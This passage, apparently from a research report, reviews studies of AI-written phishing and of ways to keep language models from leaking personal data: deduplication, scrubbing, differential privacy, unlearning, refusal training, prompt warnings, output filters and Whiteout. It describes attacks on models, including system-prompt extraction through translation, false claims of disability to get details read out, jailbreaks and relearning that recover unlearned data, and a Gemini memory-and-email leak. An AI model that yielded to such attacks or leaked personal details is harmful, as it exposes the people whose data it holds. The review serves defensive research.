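A survey in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why more information does not always make a better phishing email. The researchers asked 180 working Americans about their jobs, and GPT-4o used the answers to write eight emails for each person. The participants, who knew the emails were imitation phishing, rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, or investigate, delete or report the email.

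| Information in the email | Average rating out of 100 | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a colleague's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the last step made a clear difference to the share of respondents who said they would open the link. People who know they are judging phishing emails may answer differently from how they would act when busy, so the survey is better evidence for comparing details than for predicting clicks. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field test would have meant sending deceptive messages about real colleagues to real workplaces.

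In written comments, participants cited an email's fit with their work 220 times as a reason to trust it and 109 times as a reason to suspect it. One noticed that an email referred to lesson plans, which they never wrote. Others expected such a message by phone or chat. A wrong detail can therefore hurt an attack more than no detail. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so a real attacker who relied on web searches would make more of these mistakes.

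The survey also found that, among people who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% with the least information to 28% with the most, while the share who would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%. With fewer reports, security teams have less chance to warn other employees.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used public Instagram posts from 200 accounts instead of workplace information. They had several models write roughly 18,000 emails based on the posts. Human and AI raters compared these with some 4,000 real phishing messages and rated the AI emails as more personal and believable. Ten posts were enough, because later posts added few new facts.

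Only one or two details in a typical email came from the person's account, and the models invented most of the other names and places. The team did not send any of the emails, so the study did not test whether recipients would notice the invented details. Personal details also helped attackers long before chat models existed. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an experiment in which information from social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%.

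### Why click rates from different studies do not compare

The same kind of attack drew clicks from 54% of people in one experiment and about 10% in another, but the difference does not mean that models became worse at phishing in between.

| Experiment | What recipients expected | Comparison email | AI-written email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 112 people | Marketing emails | 19–28% | 30–44% |
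| Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | Marketing emails | 12% | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen, 108 older people | Emails for a study | None | 4.5% of emails, 11% of people |
| Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 employees | A phishing test | 5.9% | 10.4% |

The recruits in the second experiment had signed up for emails about their interests, so an email about their research was close to what they expected. The employees in Braunschweig had just received a warning about phishing. The second experiment also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than the models used in Braunschweig.

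Click rates vary between emails even within a single workplace. Two tests at the same German university in 2024 used emails asking staff to reset a password, and their click rates were 5.3% and 7.0%. The similar email in the 2026 study had a click rate of 4.1%. Staff may have become more careful, but the tests also covered different groups of employees.

Comparing the AI email with another email in the same experiment removes many of these differences, but not all, because researchers choose the comparison email. In the 101-person trial, Heiding and colleagues used the text of ordinary spam and toned it down until it passed email filters. It is easier for an AI email to do four or five times as well as such a message than as a good generic scam.

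Three larger trials tested AI-written emails that were not tailored to individual recipients. Bethany and colleagues' *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) tested lateral phishing, in which the email appears to come from inside the organisation, on about 9,000 employees of a large American public university over 11 months. Czybik and colleagues report that the AI emails in that trial could match human ones. They also describe the other two trials. A study by Weinz and colleagues had 36,699 participants at three organisations, and click rates exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly at smaller companies. A master's thesis by Sniegowski had 23,743 participants and found that fine-tuned models often wrote more credible emails.

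The 30% rate for emails without personal details in Weinz and colleagues' study is three times the rate for personalised emails in Braunschweig. This is probably because the organisations, their training and the emails were different, not because personalisation makes phishing less effective. The large trials agree with the Braunschweig result on one point, that a model can write a generic phishing email about as well as a person.

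### What criminals do with chatbots

Reuters interviewed three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. All three said they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and write believable answers to victims' questions. One said it was the AI tool scammers used most. Three interviews cannot show how common this is, but they are firsthand accounts.

They also describe the use of models in long conversations with victims, which the experiments did not test. Scammers in a compound may talk to a victim for weeks before asking for money, and a model that answers quickly in the victim's language could help more with those conversations than with the first message. An email experiment ends when someone clicks, so click rates would not measure this benefit.

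AI companies have found similar misuse on their own services. Anthropic told Reuters that it had banned scammers who tried to use Claude for phishing, and that people were using the model to make their messages more believable. According to Heiding and Lermen, OpenAI reports having disrupted more than forty malicious networks, though that figure is not limited to phishing. These reports confirm that the misuse is real but are a poor guide to its extent, because each company can count only what it detects on its own service. Such monitoring would have missed the software from the Braunschweig experiment, which ran on a private machine.

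Crime statistics also leave it unclear whether AI-written phishing works in practice. Phishing complaints from Americans aged 60 and over rose more than eightfold in 2024, according to FBI figures in the Reuters report. The FBI says that criminals use AI to commit fraud on a larger scale, but investigators can seldom tell from a complaint who or what wrote the message. Phishing was also growing before chat models became popular. Heiding and colleagues cite an increase of more than 200% in incidents reported to the FBI between 2019 and 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only near the end of that period.

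It is also unclear whether criminals are sending more personalised emails. Francia and colleagues point out that industry reports cannot show whether phishing is becoming more targeted because they count different things, such as complaints or confirmed breaches. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate from the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. If that is roughly right, a small shift towards personalised emails could do a lot of damage without much change in the total number of phishing emails.

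Proofpoint is more sceptical, arguing in a December 2026 article, *2026: The Year of AI Slop*, that criminals' use of AI in email campaigns is much sloppier than the warnings suggest. Proofpoint sees a great deal of real email, which none of the academic studies did. But it sells email security, so it has an interest in how people see the threat. Its view of criminal email may also be skewed, because careless messages are easier to catch and to recognise as AI-written than good ones. Even so, its argument fits the Braunschweig result, where a person wrote far more effective emails than the software did from the same facts.

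The experiments show what a careful team can achieve with AI. Most criminals may take much less care, but they do not need much to make a profit. Under Heiding and colleagues' middle assumptions, a click is worth about $3.20 on average, so an email that costs five cents breaks even if 1.6% of recipients click, not counting the sender's time. The generic emails in Braunschweig had a higher click rate than that, even among staff who had been warned.

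## Protecting personal data during training

To help keep a model from memorising personal data, developers can use software to remove repeated passages and personal details from the text before training. During training, they can use differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the model. If the model still memorises personal data, they can try to make it unlearn that data after training.

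### Removing duplicates

Deduplication helps because models mostly memorise repeated text. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that when a passage occurred 10 times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurred once.

Many web collections no longer contain identical pages, but the same paragraph can still appear on many different pages. A stricter method removes repeated runs of at least 50 tokens, which it finds with a suffix array, the sorted index that Nasr and colleagues used to search for memorised text. Kandpal and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion weights, one trained on an ordinary web collection and the other on the same collection with these repeats removed. In a million samples from each, the second model produced about a twentieth as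 much training text as the first.

This filter misses contact details because they are short. The same email address can appear in thousands of messages without being part of a repeated run of 50 tokens. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) adapts the method to email collections by deleting only the headers that contain a repeated address and keeping the messages.

Deduplication can miss near-copies. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), it reduced memorization of passages that had occurred up to about 100 times in the original data, but not of those that had occurred more often. The suggested reason is that the software missed some near-duplicates. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested the effect of near-copies by inserting 100-token passages into books, fine-tuning a small model on them, and measuring how well an attacker could tell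 the inserted passages from unseen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.59 for passages inserted once and 0.90 for those inserted ten times. It was still 0.87 when four tokens differed from copy to copy.

In the group's later results, which Ntumba (2026) describes in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, a copy with a tenth of its text changed had 60% to 80% of the effect of an exact copy. In real training data, passages with 1,000 exact copies also had more than 20,000 near-copies. A stricter filter could catch more of these near-copies but would also remove useful text.

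A model can leak personal facts even when the training text containing them has been paraphrased. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained open models on web text with made-up biographies inserted up to 256 times each. When an attacker already knew most of a biography, the model with 8 billion weights got the missing detail right almost every time after only 16 insertions. Models trained on paraphrased biographies also leaked. At high repetition, an attacker who knew only the name did better against the larger paraphrase-trained model than against the model trained on exact copies, probably because varied wording teaches a model the link between a person and a fact instead of one fixed string.

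Wei and colleagues suggest two further precautions. Their models memorised less of the inserted text when the surrounding collection was five times larger, and retained almost none of it when it appeared only in the first quarter of training. They kept the number of insertions fixed, which may explain why their first result differs from that of Li, Hong and colleagues, who extracted more addresses from the Pythia models the longer those models had trained. Longer training on Pythia's data also meant more Enron emails. Placing personal data early in training may protect it less than the second result suggests, since the Janus attack recovered addresses that GPT-2 had apparently forgotten during later training.

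Perfect deduplication would still leave one copy of everything. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), which proposed the 50-token method, warns that the method does not remove bank passwords or medical records, which should not be in the training data at all.

### Scrubbing personal details

Scrubbing aims to remove personal details from the training text, however often they occur. A small model trained to recognise names, places, dates and similar items labels them, and software deletes them or replaces them with a placeholder such as "[NAME]". The developer then trains on the altered text. In tests by Li, Hong and colleagues with the smallest LLaMA-2, scrubbing took much less time than training, at 0.04 seconds per example compared with 0.59.

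The method protects only what the labelling model detects, so an unusual name or a misspelt address may remain. It also leaves the surrounding details in place. Staab and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could often still infer where people lived after a commercial tool had anonymised their comments, and a neighbour may still recognise a case from a court judgment without names. Removing more context would reduce some of these risks, but the language model would have less to learn from.

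### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy does not depend on anyone recognising personal data. It limits how much the finished model can depend on any one training example, whatever that example contains. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in a single example, and for every set *S* of possible results. The symbols have these meanings:

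- *M*(*D*) is the model that results from training on *D*. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different models, and *P* is the probability over those choices.
- *S* is any group of possible models, such as all those that answer a certain question with a particular patient's phone number.
- ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0, *e*<sup>ε</sup> is 1 and, apart from δ, the example makes no difference at all.
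- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which developers set close to zero.

Suppose *D* contains the patient's record and *D′* does not. If training on *D′* would almost never produce a model that gives out the phone number, then training on *D* can do so only slightly more often when ε and δ are small. This also holds for future attacks, because the guarantee depends on how the model was trained, not on any particular prompt.

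The privacy guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a record was or was not in the training data. Leaving δ aside, examining the model can multiply those odds by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. At ε = 2 that is about 7.4, so the attacker can become at most 88% sure. At ε = 8 it is about 2,981, so the guarantee would still hold if the attacker became 99.97% sure.

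### Clipping and noise

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. The usual private version, DP-SGD, alters this procedure:

1. The software draws a random batch of *B* examples and computes a separate gradient *g<sub>i</sub>* for each one.
2. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit *C*:

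$$\bar{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right)$$

3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and divides by *B*:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \bar{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

4. It uses the result to adjust the weights, then starts again with a new batch.

Here ‖*g<sub>i</sub>*‖ is the length of a gradient, and the term with 𝒩 is noise drawn from a bell curve, separately for each weight, with standard deviation σ*C*. If *C* is 1 and an unusual record produces a gradient of length 50, clipping cuts its influence to a fiftieth. The noise then obscures whether the record contributed. The model can still learn patterns shared by thousands of examples, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. A separate calculation gives the ε and δ for the whole run, based on σ, how the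 batches were drawn and the number of steps.

### The test on LLaMA-2

Li, Hong and colleagues compared scrubbing with differential privacy on the same task as before, fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA-2 on European court judgments. They measured how many personal details an attacker could extract, and how well four membership tests distinguished judgments in the training set from others. They also measured perplexity on judgments outside the training set. A perplexity of 8 means the model's next-token predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

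| Protection | Details extracted | Membership tests (50% is guessing) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 95.0–97.9% | 7.53 |
| Scrubbing | 4.0% | 74.1–87.3% | 14.01 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 3.2% | 48.7–50.9% | 8.02 |

Both methods stopped most of the extraction, but scrubbing raised perplexity by 86% and differential privacy by 6.5%. Some of scrubbing's increase may come from the placeholders, since a model trained on them will expect "[NAME]" where ordinary text has a name. Scrubbing also did much less to hide which judgments the model had trained on, because the model could still memorise the rest of each document. Differential privacy protects the whole example, but it made training about 20% slower.

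At ε = 8, the formal guarantee is loose enough to permit an attack far better than guessing, yet all four membership tests fell to chance level. The measured protection was therefore much stronger than the guaranteed protection, but only against the attacks that Li, Hong and colleagues tried. Against future attacks, a company can rely only on the formal guarantee, with its factor of 2,981.

### Why fine-tuning does not settle the cost

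LLaMA-2 had already learned English and a good deal about the law in its original training, without any clipping or noise, so fine-tuning only had to adapt it to one kind of document. A model trained privately from the start must learn everything from noisy gradients. The small rise in perplexity therefore does not show that a developer could train a whole model this way with little loss in performance.

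Private fine-tuning also leaves the original training data unprotected, so an address that LLaMA-2 had memorised from a web page would still be in its weights. However, private fine-tuning protects the fine-tuning data, which is more at risk. Du and colleagues report that membership tests work much better on fine-tuning data than on original training data.

Perplexity may also hide some of the cost. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles from their titles, and checked each claim against the original. Privately tuned models often had *lower* perplexity than the ordinary one but made more factual errors. These are the shares of correct claims in two groups of articles written after GPT-J's original training data was collected:

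| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not measurably improve accuracy, so the privacy protection had removed the benefit of the training. Li, Hong and colleagues' comparison could not have shown this because it did not include LLaMA-2 before fine-tuning. Another language model assigned the accuracy scores. It agreed only moderately with human readers, but the readers saw the same tendency. In the better articles, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the claims from the model fine-tuned at ε = 16.

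Ramesh and colleagues attribute the errors to noise spreading probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. The model then fills a gap with an invented fact instead of leaving it out. A fact had to recur several times in the training data before a privately tuned model learned it. The method should keep a model from learning one patient's diagnosis, but it also keeps the model from learning a rare drug interaction.

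### VaultGemma

Google tested private training from scratch with VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion weights. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, much stricter than in the LLaMA-2 test. Google trained the model on the same collection of 13 trillion tokens, mainly English text, that it used for the earlier Gemma 2.

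The training needed batches of about 518,000 sequences per step for 100,000 steps, on 2,048 specialised chips. The noise on each weight had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times *C*, the most that one sequence could contribute. This noise is large enough to obscure one sequence's contribution but small compared with the sum of half a million. For a given amount of computing power, private training therefore works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training, according to Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025).

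| Model | Easy science questions (ARC-E) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, no differential privacy | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, released in 2019 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Differential privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, which is a newer design. Still, the largest loss is in general knowledge, which fits Ramesh and colleagues' findings that VaultGemma was less factual than the ordinary Gemma models and that private training from scratch harmed accuracy more than private fine-tuning.

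Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it supplied the next 50. VaultGemma produced no exact or near-exact copies, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some. Chat training can hide memorised text from this kind of test, as it did in GPT-3.5, but VaultGemma had no chat training.

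However, VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. In the worst case, seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14, and *e*<sup>14</sup> is about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma can generally reproduce a fact if many sequences contain it. This could include an address at the bottom of hundreds of emails, so developers still need to remove duplicates. Where it is clear which data belongs to which user, Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit.

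Google does not appear to have released a successor to VaultGemma. The posts on Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page from December 2025 to October 2026 cover other privacy work, and Ramesh and colleagues were still using VaultGemma as their privately pretrained model in September 2026.

### Unlearning after training

Someone may ask a company to delete their data after a model has been trained on it. European law gives people a right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten. In *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, Ribero (2026) cites this right as one reason to develop unlearning methods.

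The developer starts with a forget set, the data to remove, and a retain set, which stands for everything the model should keep. Exact unlearning means training again from the beginning without the forget set, which is very expensive for a large model. Most methods instead adjust the existing weights θ. A simple one minimises

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

where each *L* is the model's prediction error on one set and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign pushes the error on the forget set up while the first term keeps the other error low.

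A developer first has to know what belongs in the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) points out that existing methods assume a precise list and offer no way to find out which facts about a person a model has memorised. A request to delete everything about one private individual rarely includes such a list.

Removing those facts without harming others is also difficult. Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on their largest Hubble model, using biographies it had seen 256 times. With each method, they tried to remove half of the biographies and keep the rest. Every method that weakened the model's knowledge of the unwanted biographies also damaged its knowledge of the others, and none came close to matching a model that had never seen the unwanted ones but still knew the rest.

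Granting one person's request to remove their data could expose someone else's, even with exact unlearning. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that when researchers removed some email addresses and retrained the model, it began to reveal other addresses that they had not been able to extract before.

The cheaper methods often hide the data without deleting it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found that unlearned models still held the supposedly forgotten information in their hidden states (internal representations). Chen and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-2 after ordinary forgetting. A differently worded question or a jailbreak may then recover the information. Hubble's paraphrase results help explain why, since making one wording of a fact improbable need not affect the other wordings a model has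 learned.

Further training can also reverse unlearning, in an attack called relearning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested a method designed to resist this. After the model trained on facts outside the forget set, its score on the forgotten facts rose to 58%. A company that makes a model unlearn someone's details could therefore restore them by accident if it later fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose.

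The same paper's method, JensUn, did better. When the researchers retrained the model on two of five forgotten topics, it correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three after 200 training steps and 9 after 1,000. The rate was low but still rising. The method proposed in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, which trains a model to remove information from its hidden states, also resisted relearning and jailbreaks better than earlier methods. Neither result covers every attack, and this kind of unlearning has no guarantee like that of differential privacy.

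Checking that a model has forgotten someone's data remains hard, so a company that tells a person their data is gone from its chatbot would struggle to prove it. In June 2026, Ribero's team at Google published a statistical test that can detect whether two sets of results come from different sources. The test could help an auditor compare a model that has unlearned data with one that never trained on it, but Nachez notes in *Machine unlearning* that the team has not yet validated it on large language models.

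## Protecting personal data when the model is in use

A developer that cannot remove personal data from a finished model can still try to keep the data from reaching the wrong person. The companies and people who use the model can add their own protections. Each of these protections covers only some kinds of leak.

| Control | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Plain requests for a private person's details | Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and details the model does not treat as private |
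| Warning in the system prompt | Disclosures the operator can describe in advance | Persistent or disguised requests |
| Output filter | Exact copies of known text, and recognisable formats | Translated or reworded text |
| Redaction before sending | Names and numbers in the user's own text | Clues in the remaining text, and anything the model memorised |
| Limits on memory and tools | Leaks of details unrelated to the task | Private details stored beside the ones the task needs |
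| Block on one person | Answers about someone who has asked for protection | Everyone who has not asked or cannot prove who they are |

### What refusal training covers

OpenAI told four Canadian privacy authorities that it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when an ordinary search would find it. The authorities' findings appear in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). They found that OpenAI's categories of private information were narrower than the legal definition, which also covers opinions and rumours about a person. OpenAI did not let the investigators examine its systems, so they relied largely on its written statements and interviews with its staff.

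Newer models also protect some personal details much better than others. In *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed four models 500 computer-generated pictures of sticky notes, each with an invented detail such as a password or a phone number. The user claimed to own the note and asked for help reading it. GPT-5.2 read out every date of birth, 88% of the email addresses and 86% of the phone numbers, but only 2% of the credit card numbers and 1% of the social security numbers. It may have learned to refuse certain formats without learning what makes information private. It gave little protection to the contact details, which a phisher needs first.

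Claude 4 disclosed the detail in 74.4% of cases. In 89% of those answers it added a privacy warning, but only after giving the detail in full. If the answer goes straight to another program, that program receives the detail despite the warning.

Some of these answers may not be leaks. If the user is telling the truth, reading the note aloud is the help they need. On a smaller set of images, GPT-5.2's disclosure rate rose from 36.5% to 72.9% when the user instead claimed to have a visual impairment. An attacker can make that claim falsely, but a model that ignores it will fail blind people. The study did not measure how often the models wrongly refused honest users.

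### Warnings in the system prompt

An operator can add a warning to the system prompt in a minute, without retraining the model. In published tests, the protection has ranged from almost none to complete.

| Test | Model | Leaked without a warning | Leaked with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing the system prompt | GPT-4 | 80.7% | 79.3% at best |
| Reading out sticky notes | GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 0% |
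| Reading out sticky notes | Grok-4 | 20.4% | 0% |
| Reading out sticky notes | Claude 4 | 74.4% | 2.2% |
| Reading out sticky notes | Gemini-3 Flash | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Writing emails and posts | GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 14.5% |
| Writing emails and posts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 22.8% |
| Writing emails and posts | Qwen3 4B | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The GPT-4 result comes from Li, Hong and colleagues, who tried five warnings. One described the system prompt as top secret and left the 80.7% unchanged. The two best warnings lowered it by 1.4 percentage points.

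Their scoring explains part of this, since it counted only the most successful of several requests. Suppose a warning cut the success rate of each request to 25%, and the attacker had six independent requests. The chance that at least one would work is

$$1 - (1 - 0.25)^6 \approx 0.82$$

so a warning could defeat most individual attempts and still barely change the score. Wang, Tang and colleagues sent only one request per image. Their result is closer to what happens with a single request, and the GPT-4 result is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

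The tests also differed in what the model was meant to protect. Developers have trained models to be careful with social security numbers and passwords, so a warning can reinforce that training, but a marketing assistant's system prompt looks like any other text. GPT-5.2 is also much newer than GPT-4 and may give more weight to an operator's instructions. Neither study varied these factors separately, so it is unknown how much each one contributed.

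Gemini-3 Flash gave unusual results. Its disclosure rate on the sticky notes was 60.6% with or without the warning, but the warning cut disclosures from 50% to 0% on 24 real screenshots and from 89.6% to 0% when the details came as plain text. Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the warning failed only for the sticky-note type of picture. A technical fault that kept the warning from reaching the model could also explain the unchanged rate. The screenshot result is uncertain too, because with only 24 images, a true leak rate of up to about 14% could still produce no leaks.

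Tamber and colleagues ran the test with emails and posts, where a warning cannot simply list forbidden items because the same fact may suit one recipient and not another. The warning cut the two large models' leaks by about a third, but it also made Claude Opus 4.7 leave out needed information in 16.5% of cases instead of 10.8%. It did not reduce leaks from the small Qwen model, which probably could not judge which facts suited which recipient.

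### Filters on the output

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. A jailbreak that changes the model's behaviour does not change the filter, so the filter is a useful second barrier.

The simplest filters look for exact matches. To protect a system prompt, a filter can list every run of five words in it and block any answer that contains one. If the prompt includes the sentence "Never offer refunds above fifty dollars", the filter lists "Never offer refunds above fifty" and "offer refunds above fifty dollars". An answer stating that the shop's refund limit is $50 reveals the same rule but contains neither run, and neither does a French translation. The filter only compares sequences of characters, and the operator cannot list every way to express the same meaning. Li, Hong and colleagues found that requests involving translation worked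 well against GPT-4, and they conclude that filtering cannot solve the problem.

Exact matching works better for contact details. An email address is the same in every language, and a filter can ignore the spaces and hyphens in a phone number. But the operator needs either a list of every protected number or a general pattern for phone numbers. The list is itself a sensitive file, and the pattern cannot distinguish a press office's number from a private home's. Information about an illness or a family dispute has no fixed format to match.

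A second language model could check the meaning of an answer instead, but models are unreliable judges of privacy. Tamber and colleagues asked four leading models whether 60 responses leaked sensitive information and compared the verdicts with their own judgments. Agreement averaged 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.59 when the models could read several people's comments on the same responses. A filter checking a new answer would have no such comments. It would miss some leaks and block some harmless answers.

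### Keeping data away from the model

Redaction software removes personal details from a user's text before sending it to the model. It can replace a client's name with a placeholder, keep the real name on the user's computer and put it back into the finished answer. The company running the model never receives the name, so it cannot store it or train on it. The rest of the text may still reveal facts such as where the client lives, as Staab and colleagues found. Redaction also fails when the task depends on the removed detail. For example, a model cannot check whether an applicant is old enough for a pension without the date of birth.

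Some systems choose what to remove according to the task. Tamber and colleagues describe AirGapAgent, which filters a user's data before the assistant receives it, and PAPILLON, which controls what passes between a model on the user's own machine and a stronger one in the cloud. Both depend on the filtering step choosing correctly.

Operators can also keep real records out of their system prompts. Li, Hong and colleagues describe three methods for showing a model examples drawn from private data. In one, a small model on the operator's own computer learns from the private examples and writes a general prompt. Another produces artificial examples to use instead. The third divides the real examples into groups and combines the answers the model gives for each group. All three use differential privacy to protect individual records.

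Limits on memory and tools work in a similar way. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini could send a user's saved details to an outsider because it had access to both saved memories and email. Switching off either one would have prevented this. Requiring the user to approve each message might also have prevented it, if the user read each one carefully. Such limits make the assistant less useful, however, and they cannot help when one file mixes details the assistant may share with details it should withhold, like the aid records that listed family sizes next to children's medical notes. The assistant needs the file, so it has to choose what to pass on.

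### Training an assistant to share only what is needed

In the PrivacyAlign project, Tamber and colleagues try to teach small models to make this choice. They first used three open models to generate scenarios, each with a user, a task, a set of saved memories and the results of 3 to 14 searches of the user's files and messages. They then showed people two possible responses to each scenario. Participants marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or left out something necessary, chose the better one and explained why. The collection has 1,350 pairs of responses and 3,516 sets of comments from 599 people.

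Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model writes four responses to the same task.
2. A judge compares every pair of responses and scores the difference from −2 to +2. The judge is an unchanging copy of the model from before training, and it can read what people wrote about the two original responses.
3. Each response receives a reward equal to its average score against the other three:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

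4. The algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

Here *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the judge's score for response *i* against response *j*. A response that is slightly better than two others (+1 each) and clearly better than the third (+2) scores 4/3. Very short responses lose up to four points, because a model could otherwise avoid every leak by writing almost nothing. The judge is no more capable than the model being trained, so the improvement must come from the human comments and the method rather than from copying a stronger model.

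| Model | Leaked, before and after | Left out needed information, before and after | Did neither, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 56.1% → 28.6% | 53.4% → 51.2% | 19.1% → 32.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.0% → 40.8% | 49.4% → 51.9% | 18.9% → 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.6% → 41.2% | 41.2% → 48.8% | 13.3% → 28.1% |

Leaks fell by between a third and a half. An older method rewards a model for leaving out listed sensitive phrases and including listed useful ones. It lowered Nemotron's leaks to 38.3% but raised its omissions to 61.5%, so the drop in leaks came partly from the model writing less.

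Even after the new training, only about a third of Nemotron's responses avoided both leaking something and leaving out something important. GPT-5.5 avoided both mistakes in 63.2% of cases without such training. The measure of omissions is also weak. The people who commented did not see the files the assistant had searched, so they noticed a missing fact mostly when the other response included it.

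### Blocking answers about one person

OpenAI told the Canadian authorities that it cannot currently make a model unlearn specific personal data. If a person asks it to stop ChatGPT from giving out details such as their address, OpenAI instead adds the verified details to a blocklist that keeps them out of ChatGPT's answers. It also filters them out of future training data, but they stay in the existing model's weights. OpenAI takes these steps only if it can confirm that the information belongs to the person asking and to nobody else, so people with common names may get no protection. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners criticised this gap.

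Whiteout, which Ha and colleagues published in 2026, changes a model's weights by teaching it a false answer. After someone verifies the request, the software picks a substitute, such as a wrong birthday or an address that does not exist, which avoids sending people to a stranger's house. The model then writes about ten sentences stating the false detail, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them.

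The method relies on a simple property of probabilities. A model's possible answers to a question have probabilities that add up to 1, so

$$P(\text{true answer}) \le 1 - P(\text{false answer})$$

If the model gives the false birthday 99% of the time, the true date could still be the most likely of the dates that make up the remaining 1%. To test this, the team repeatedly told the protected models that their answers were wrong and asked for another, but the models never gave the true date.

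Whiteout stopped every disclosure in tests on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Protecting one detail on that model and testing the result cost about $0.14. Whiteout withstood jailbreaks and relearning with other people's true details. Handling 500 requests together hardly affected three small models' scores on general tests. Two unlearning methods and a version that trained the model to refuse also stopped the leaks, but badly damaged the models. The comparison favours Whiteout because Ha and colleagues ran the unlearning methods without the retain set that developers normally use to limit such damage.

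The perfect score also applies only to a narrow problem. The team tested only birthdays, email addresses and home addresses, and had to train many of these details into the models first. GPT-4o-mini already refused to give home addresses, so the team tested it on celebrities' birthdays and the addresses of public buildings. They assumed that the true details were no longer on the web, since a chatbot with a search engine could otherwise look them up.

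Whiteout's larger drawback is that it works by making a model state falsehoods. Using five training sentences per fact, the team also taught two open models a wrong address for the White House and a wrong start date for the First World War. OpenAI's checks rejected some training files of this kind, but nobody checks what people do to downloaded weights. A false birthday might also conflict with European law, which gives people a right to accurate data about themselves. The person who asked for the change would have little reason to object, but an employer or bank that relied on the false date might.

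### Data-protection law

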